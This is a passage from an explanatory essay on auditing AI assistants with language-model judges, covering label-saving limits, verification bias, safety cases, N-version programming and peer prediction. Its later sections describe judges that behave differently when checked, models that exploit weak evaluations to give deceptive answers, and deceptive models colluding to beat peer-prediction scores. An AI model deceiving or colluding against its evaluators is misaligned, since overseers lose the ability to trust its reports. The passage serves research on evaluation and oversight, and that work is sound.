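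The gain is limited because the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures it is meant to find. Dorner and colleagues express this limit using the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. With any unbiased estimator, adding the judge's verdicts multiplies the effective number of correct labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Under the conditions above, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double that number.

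The saving is often much smaller. On a test of two-option questions, a judge might mark answers by comparing them with its own. If the new system gets everything right that the judge does, and more, then whenever the system is wrong, the judge has picked the same wrong option, so it marks every wrong answer correct. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge saves at most a ninth of the labels.

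The judge's raw scores also rank systems in the wrong order. If the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, a system that gets those and another 5% of the questions right will match the judge on 95% of them. A system that gets another 10% right will match it on only 90%, so the more accurate system gets the lower score.

A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily save any labels. If 95% of answers are good and a judge passes 95% of them at random, it agrees with the correct grades 90.5% of the time. Its pass rate also matches the share of good answers, but the auditor can't know that without checking, so the judge saves no labels.

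Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for the leading models of 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain was always smaller than that from doubling the number of labels, except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker one. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead helped somewhat. The models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

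The limit of two assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself. Judging can be easier. For example, a program that runs test cases can catch mistakes in code it could not have written. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to eight. In the example with 500 checked answers, the judge was wrong on 10% of answers and the assistant on 12%, so the limit was 2.4, but the actual gain was only 1.27.

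### Comparing two versions

Firms often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, but judges help less with that. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analysed 20 comparisons between versions of AI agents, using correct labels obtained by running the agents' work. On two benchmarks, AgentRewardBench and SWE-bench, the median gain from the judge was about half as large for differences between versions as for the success rate of a single version. On a third, τ-bench, it was smaller still.

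If both versions succeed at a task, or both fail, that task doesn't affect the difference between them. The difference depends only on tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails, so the judge has to get those right. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* recommends using judges for cheap screening but checking both versions' work on the same tasks before an important release.

### A few labels and several judges

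A few labels can settle questions about a panel of judges that no amount of unlabeled data could. Checking ten of the first grader's verdicts would almost certainly show whether the firm has the three good graders from the earlier example or their mirror image, because a 90% accurate grader gets at least six of ten right 99.8% of the time. The worse panel would still be useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves that with two equally common labels and independent mistakes, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70%, once the auditor knows to reverse its votes.

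Labels also show which explanation is right in the refund example, where 10% of answers either fooled all three graders or were so clear that all three got them right. Unanimous grades are right 81% of the time under the first explanation and 99% under the second. Reviewers can check 50 unanimous grades in two and a half hours. They should find about nine mistakes if the first explanation is right, and at most one or two if the second is.

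Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combine both kinds of data in a method called Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation. It uses the probabilities that several classifiers give for each item. If there are two labels and three classifiers, each item is a point in three dimensions, and items with the same correct label should tend to lie close together. The method works like this:

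1. Fit a mixture model, which treats the points as a blend of one cloud per label. The clouds can have any smooth shape.
2. Use an EM procedure like Dawid and Skene's to alternate between estimating which cloud each unlabeled item belongs to and redrawing the clouds. Checked items always stay with their correct label.
3. Draw a label for each unchecked item according to its estimated probabilities, and score the classifiers against these labels and the checked ones. Repeat and average the results.

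A few labels can be enough if the clouds are well separated, because the unlabeled items show where the clouds are and the labels only have to show which is which.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method on hospital records, online comments, molecules, pairs of sentences and news articles. On five tasks with two labels, they used 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled items and estimated four measures of performance, including accuracy. The average error was 5.1 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone, compared with 2.4 times smaller for the next best method. The accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. On the sentence pairs and news articles, where the classifiers were based on language models, the error was 2.3 times smaller.

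Errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so reducing them by a factor of 5.1 would normally take about 26 times as many labels. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to this saving, which far exceeds it, because the limit concerns unbiased estimators that learn from one judge's verdicts. Shanmugam and colleagues' method uses several classifiers, whose combined scores may be more accurate than any one of them. It also assumes that the clouds correspond to the correct labels, and its estimates can be somewhat biased if they don't.

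The bias was evidently small on these datasets, but it could be large for the firm. If 10% of the assistant's answers relied on the old refund policy and every classifier accepted that policy, those answers would lie in the middle of the "acceptable" cloud. A random sample of 20 labeled answers would include none of them about one time in eight, and one or two might not be enough to correct the model.

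The advantage also shrinks as labels accumulate. The method reduced the error in estimating accuracy by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. It seems most useful when labels are too scarce to give a reliable estimate on their own. Shanmugam and colleagues drew the labeled and unlabeled items from the same distribution and left distribution shift to future work.

### Choosing which answers to check

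The judges' verdicts suggest where the mistakes are, so using them to choose which answers to check seems less wasteful than checking at random. But a sample chosen this way gives misleading error rates unless the auditor corrects for how it was chosen.

Take the grader that flags 600 of 5,000 answers, and suppose that reviewers check all 600 but only a tenth of the 4,400 that it passed. On average they would find:

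| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 373 | 227 |
| Passed, one in ten checked | 9 | 431 |

If we count only the checked answers, the grader seems to catch 373 of 382 bad answers (98%) and pass 431 of 658 good ones (66%). The true rates are 80% and 95%. This distortion is called verification bias, and it usually skews the error rates of medical tests in the same direction.

If the auditor knows each answer's chance of selection, they can correct for it by weighting each checked answer by one divided by that chance. Each of the nine missed answers then counts as ten, so the grader is estimated to catch 373 of about 463, or roughly 80%. This estimate is unbiased but imprecise, because it depends heavily on those nine answers. If reviewers had checked only flagged answers, no weighting could have recovered the sensitivity, because the passed answers would have had no chance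 of selection.

Checking only the answers on which graders disagree causes a similar problem, though it is an efficient way to choose the better grader. Suppose two graders disagree on 1,000 of 5,000 answers, and checks show that grader 1 is right on 70% of those and grader 2 on the other 30%. Grader 1 is then right on 400 more answers, so its accuracy is 8 percentage points higher. The other 4,000 answers don't affect this difference, because the graders are either both right or both wrong on each of them.

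Checking only the answers on which two graders disagree reveals very little about how accurate a grader is overall. For example, the graders might agree on 80% of answers, and the checks might show that grader 1 is right on 70% of the rest. If the graders are always right when they agree, grader 1's overall accuracy is 94%. If they are right on 80% of the answers they agree on, it is 78%. Reporting only the result for the checked answers would give 70%.

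The auditor needs to sample both the answers the graders agree about and those they disagree about. Suppose the graders are right on 95% of the answers they agree about, so grader 1's accuracy is 90%, and reviewers have time for 200 checks. Sampling at random estimates that accuracy with a standard error of 2.1 points. The best division is about 70 disagreements and 130 agreements, which reduces the error to 1.9 points. Disagreements get about a third of the checks even though they make up only a fifth of the answers, but most checks should still go to agreements.

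### When there is no single correct answer

All of these methods treat the reviewers' labels as correct. But some questions have more than one reasonable answer, so even a careful reviewer can't give a single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of whether a long answer is helpful and whether a remark is toxic, which can depend on cultural context. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this "rating indeterminacy".

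The usual procedure is to ask several people for one rating each, combine their ratings into a single label, and count how often the judge matches it. Suppose 100 people rate a remark. Thirty think it is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 40 think either rating would be reasonable. The share who say "toxic" will be 30% if those 40 give the writer the benefit of the doubt, and 70% if they err on the side of caution. The majority label therefore depends entirely on how the undecided raters choose.

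A judge that understands an ambiguous remark just as people do will seem wrong if it chooses a different label. Another judge may choose the same label as people for the wrong reason. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help, because each rating records only the final choice. Guerdan and colleagues show that you can't recover raters' views from the ratings alone unless the options cover every view a rater could hold.

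One solution is to ask raters to select every rating they consider reasonable. The paper calls these selections a response set. Another is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Either way, the auditor can tell whether raters disagree about a remark or most of them are undecided.

Guerdan and colleagues also suggest testing the judge on the decision it will be used for. If a firm uses a judge to block toxic remarks, it first has to make a policy choice about how many people must find a remark toxic before the firm blocks it. It can then test how often the judge and the human raters would make the same decision. If the firm only wants to report the share of toxic remarks, it can compare the judge's total with the human total. A judge that wrongly blocks 5% of remarks and wrongly allows another 5% would get the total right but make the wrong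 decision on 10% of remarks.

People also make careless mistakes, so not every disagreement is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues model these mistakes separately from differences of interpretation, but for simplicity they assume that all raters are equally prone to them.

Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference also usually relies on a single human rating per item. In the earlier example, the estimated share of acceptable answers was 88%, with a standard error of 1.40 points. If either grade would be reasonable for 10% of the answers, telling reviewers to pass doubtful answers instead of failing them could raise the estimate by 10 points, about seven times the standard error. Checking 5,000 answers instead of 500 would shrink the standard error but not this 10-point difference. It would be more informative to report separate shares for answers that are clearly acceptable,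 answers that are clearly unacceptable, and answers for which either grade would be reasonable.

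## Can an audit without labels support a claim that a system is safe?

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to use the firm's assistant to answer questions about medicines. A wrong answer about a dose could put a customer in hospital, so the chain asks for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a definition under which a safety case must provide evidence that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until they retire the system. The practice formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

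The firm's main claim might be that at most 1 in 10,000 answers gives dangerous advice. It also has to state when this holds, such as for which medicines, which customers and which version of the assistant. It must then state how wrong the figure could be if one of its assumptions fails. If the true rate could be a hundred times higher when graders share mistakes, the chain can't rely on the claim just because it seems plausible that graders err independently.

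### Thirty thousand checks

If a share $p$ of answers is dangerous, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen answers include no dangerous ones is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is 5% or less, a clean sample lets the firm claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$. The number of checks it needs is therefore

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if $n$ checks find no failures, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks. That is only six days of answers, but at three minutes each it would take reviewers 1,500 hours.

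A good assistant can easily fail this test. If its true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed maximum, reviewers still have a 78% chance of finding at least one among 30,000 answers. If they find exactly one, the sample must contain about 47,000 answers to support the same claim.

The reviewers also have to be right. If they recognise only 80% of dangerous answers, a clean sample of 30,000 supports a bound of 1 in 8,000. If they never recognise a certain kind of danger, the sample gives no bound on it. A grader that nobody has checked might recognise 80% of dangerous answers or none, so 30,000 clean grades from it don't give any bound.

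### Why agreement can't replace the checks

A panel of graders may catch more dangerous answers than a single grader, depending on whether its members miss the same ones. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's draft answers are dangerous, that each of three graders misses 10% of those, and that the firm withholds any answer that at least one grader flags. If the graders miss dangerous answers independently, all three miss one in a thousand of them, so 1 in 100,000 draft answers would be dangerous and reach a customer. If they all miss the same ones, 1 in 1,000 would. The firm's claim is true in the first case, but in the second the rate is ten times what the firm claims, even though each grader is equally good in both.

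To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the firm must show that at most 1% of dangerous answers get past all three graders. By the rule of three, this takes 300 dangerous answers, each caught by at least one grader. If 1 in 100 answers is dangerous, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 random answers to find 300, so the panel saves no work. Searching only the flagged answers would be quicker, but it can't show what the panel misses because a grader has already caught every dangerous answer among them. The firm could also ask experts to write 300 dangerous answers. That might well expose a weakness in the panel, but if the panel caught them all, the result would support the bound only if the invented answers resembled the assistant's real mistakes.

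If the firm instead multiplied the judges' error rates, assuming their errors were independent, it could greatly underestimate the chance that all of them are wrong. Unanimous panels of language models can be wrong hundreds of times more often than independence predicts, as Kohli's nine judges were. Engineers who build aircraft controls were tempted to make the same assumption decades ago.

### The limits of testing life-critical software

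*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If engineers tested one copy of such a system until it failed, they would wait more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

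One proposed solution was N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority's output. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail on one in a million inputs and run once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

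Testing whether the programs fail independently is as hard as testing the whole system. The voting system fails whenever two programs fail together, so engineers have to show that no two programs fail together more often than they want to claim the system fails. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and most likely see no coincident failures. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

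Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove that programs fail independently, but can't establish it for extremely reliable systems. They also reject more elaborate models of how programs fail together, because engineers can fit those models only to systems that fail often enough to observe. Littlewood likewise argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

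Ordinary testing can check whether the firm meets its target of 1 in 10,000, so for the firm the issue is the cost of testing. A target of one in a billion would require three billion checks, or 150 million hours of reviewers' time. Fast computers don't solve this, because somebody or something still has to decide whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli allow for one favourable case, in which a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. Engineers could test that system adequately in 16 days. A judge that makes very few decisions might be testable in the same way, but only if a program can mark those decisions reliably.

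### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Some advocates of N-version programming had suggested that two programs could test each other. Engineers would run both on many inputs and count an output as correct whenever the programs agreed, so nobody would have to work out the right answers. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they couldn't detect mistakes the programs shared.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson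 then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. At least three programs failed together on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed together on two of them.

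The programmers worked separately, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

Some programmers made the same mathematical mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Programs could also fail together because of unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code, if unusual inputs exposed both.

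### The criticism and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote these objections at length and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that the programs were casual classroom work and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. More persuasive evidence comes from a NASA-led group that tested 20 programs developed at four universities by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that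 the programs failed independently.

The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment that found very few identical faults. But programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and according to Knight and Leveson, the UCLA experimenters hadn't published an analysis of coincident failures.

Another objection was that the task was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer specification prescribed many of the algorithms, so its programmers had less freedom to differ. But the programs in both experiments were tiny by industrial standards, and students wrote all of them. Knight and Leveson had always limited their conclusion to the problem they tested, and they didn't claim that N-version programming was useless.

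Voting cut the average failure rate from about 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40 for a three-program system. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

### What carries over to AI judges

The firm can't apply these numbers to its graders. Knight and Leveson's programs were nearly perfect, while language models make many more mistakes when they judge. Voting also improved accuracy much more for the programs than for Kohli's nine judges.

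The reasons for the coincidences do carry over to language models. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and models can learn the same misconception from overlapping training text, much as people who never communicate can learn it from the same textbooks. Whether separate versions fail independently also matters again in software because, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many versions of the same program now that language models make this cheap.

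One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar mistakes at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. The difference between a wrong result and no result can still matter when a firm has a safe alternative, such as passing the question to a pharmacist. But it doesn't help much when graders can output only "safe" or "dangerous", because graders that are wrong about the same question always give the same answer.

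### Judges with a stake

The students in Virginia and Irvine were trying to be right. Models of honest error, such as Dawid and Skene's, describe each judge by fixed error rates and can fail badly when something other than the correct answer determines the verdict.

Training judges to agree is one way to cause this. Suppose the firm rewards each grader for matching the others, and most answers are acceptable. When a grader detects a subtle mistake, the others will probably miss it, so the grader scores better by passing the answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses this kind of reward and finds that, in what it calls natural settings, reports drift towards a consensus that carries no information. If that happened here, the graders' agreement rate would rise towards 100% and their grades would become useless.

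Judges can also share an incentive even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing. If the firm trains all its judges on customer satisfaction, they may all learn to pass confident answers that customers like, even wrong ones, and their agreement would then look like accuracy.

A judge might also behave differently when it is being checked. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) cites earlier demonstrations that language models can exploit weak evaluations and give deceptive results. If a judge can tell which answers reviewers will check, they can't use its accuracy on those answers to estimate its accuracy on the rest. The firm can largely prevent this by recording all the grades first and then choosing at random which ones to check. A sample chosen this way is valid for that day's grades even if the judge is trying to deceive reviewers, but the judge might still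 behave differently next month.

### Paying for honest reports

Economists have tried to change the incentive itself. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) developed a method called peer prediction for cases where nobody can check a report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* gives the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller on eBay. She still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so if the site rewarded buyers for agreeing with each other, she would hide her bad one.

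Peer prediction uses one buyer's report to forecast another buyer's report. The first buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second buyer's actual report. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a poor one. The chance that the next buyer has a good experience is then 71% after a good experience and 54% after a bad one.

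| Her report after a bad experience | Forecast that the other buyer reports "good" | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 54% | 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 |
| "good" | 71% | 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75 |

She does better by being honest, even though she expects the other buyer to disagree with her. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in general, meaning that each person's best choice is to report honestly if everyone else does. The proof assumes that the method uses the right probabilities. It also relies again on conditional independence, which here means that buyers' experiences are independent once the product's quality is fixed.

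Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If every buyer always reports "good", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. A buyer who switched to "bad" alone would score −0.62, so none of them gains by switching. These reports are useless, yet they score higher than honest ones, which average −0.63.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to adjust the scores so that honesty scores highest when there are two possible reports. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a large class of methods that aren't given the probabilities in advance can't make honesty score higher than every arrangement in which people consistently swap the labels, such as saying "good" for "bad". These arrangements are another form of the mirror solution of the agreement equations.

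Raters can also coordinate on something that is easier to observe than quality. If they all judge answers by length, they will agree more often than if they try to judge the medical advice. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) compares several peer-prediction methods with random checks against correct answers. It finds that raters can earn more from an easy-to-observe, low-quality signal than from honest effort, and that adding peer prediction to random checks doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to prevent this.

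### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues applied the idea to language models. A small model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, before and after it reads another model's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ receives the score

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 20% to 50%, the score is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −0.69. Subtracting the second term removes the reward for saying what the expert already expects, so models that all give the same fixed answer score zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium gives models a higher score than honesty if all the models share the same initial beliefs. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the result for large and varied groups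 of models.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model that read the answers had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. Peer prediction was also better than ordinary grading at detecting deception by models much larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answers it reads, so honest answers help it more and deceptive ones hurt it more.

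The scores are much less reliable for single answers. Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using 36 combinations of expert and model. The honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

Collusion is a bigger problem for a safety case because the theorems cover only a model that deceives alone. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, but were mixed when three were.

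Even if peer prediction worked perfectly, its scores would only rank models by how informative they are. The ranking may help a developer choose between two graders, but the developer couldn't tell from it how often the better one misses a dangerous answer.

### What unlabeled evidence is good for

A safety case also has to deal with evidence against it, and unlabeled decisions can provide very strong evidence of this kind. If a no-knowledge alarm proves that two graders can't both be 95% accurate on each label, the firm has to withdraw its claim that they are. The proof holds even if the graders are colluding or their makers are lying about how they work.

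Disagreement can also prevent harm when a system has a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. If the programs' outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals near Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. A pharmacy could pass a question to a pharmacist whenever its graders disagree. This would keep some mistakes from reaching customers without requiring an estimate of the graders' accuracy, though it wouldn't catch mistakes that the graders share.

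Disagreement also shows reviewers where they are most likely to find mistakes, as it did with Kohli's panel. The firm can use any dangerous answers they find this way to fix the assistant, but it shouldn't report these findings as a failure rate.

A fall in agreement can reveal an unannounced change, such as an update to a model the firm rents from another company. The fall may be harmless, but the firm can notice it from a day's grades and order some checks. Steady agreement is less useful as evidence that the system is safe, as in the refund example.

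### Agreeing on what counts as dangerous

All of this assumes that everyone means the same thing by "dangerous". *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies what happens when an instruction has more than one reasonable reading. For example, a firm might tell a judge to label comments "toxic" or "safe" without mentioning sarcasm. Whether the comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic then depends on whether the label covers sarcastic attacks or only literal insults.

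Suppose that both labels are reasonable for 10% of comments, and that another system has to learn the task from the judge's labels alone. Any label it gives one of those comments is wrong under one of the two readings. Its errors on those comments under the two readings therefore add up to 10% of all comments, so under at least one reading it mislabels 5% or more of all comments. More labels from the same judge don't lower this minimum, because the judge would give the same labels whichever reading the firm intended.

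Anahtarci measured how often a small Qwen model gave substantial probability to more than one label. One wording of the instruction produced measurable ambiguity, while a paraphrase produced none. The result applies only to that model and that wording, so an auditor can't take a score of zero as proof that people would agree.

The pharmacies could have the same problem. Suppose 1% of answers give the right dose but leave out a warning about alcohol. Reviewers who check 30,000 answers should find about 300 failures if they count these as dangerous, but might find none if they don't. The firm has to define in writing what counts as dangerous before anyone starts checking.

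### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence that can support it | What unlabeled decisions can add |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 answers is dangerous | about 30,000 random, correct checks without a failure | suggest where to look for failures |
| Every grader is at least 95% accurate on each label | random checks of answers with each label | sometimes disprove it |
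| The graders never miss the same dangerous answer | many known dangerous answers, representative of real ones | no support, since a shared miss looks like agreement |
| The assistant is as safe as it was at launch | new random checks | show that something has changed |
| A pharmacist sees every answer the graders disagree about | records of what happened to each answer | establish it, together with those records |
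| "Dangerous" has a clear meaning | a written definition that reviewers apply consistently | reveal some ambiguities |

Unlabeled decisions can help establish only one of these claims outright, the one about the pharmacist, because it concerns what the firm does with the grades and not whether they are right. That claim is worth including in a safety case, but the firm shouldn't substitute it for the claim about dangerous answers.

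The 30,000 checks also cover only the assistant and the questions that reviewers sampled. If the firm replaces the assistant or the pharmacies start serving care homes, unlabeled data can't in general show whether the bound still holds, because the same data can fit very different error rates. The firm would have to pay for new checks or argue that the change doesn't matter.

A weaker claim may take less work to support. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 checks, or 150 hours of reviewers' time. The pharmacies might accept that bound for questions about how to store medicines, while sending every question about doses to a pharmacist.
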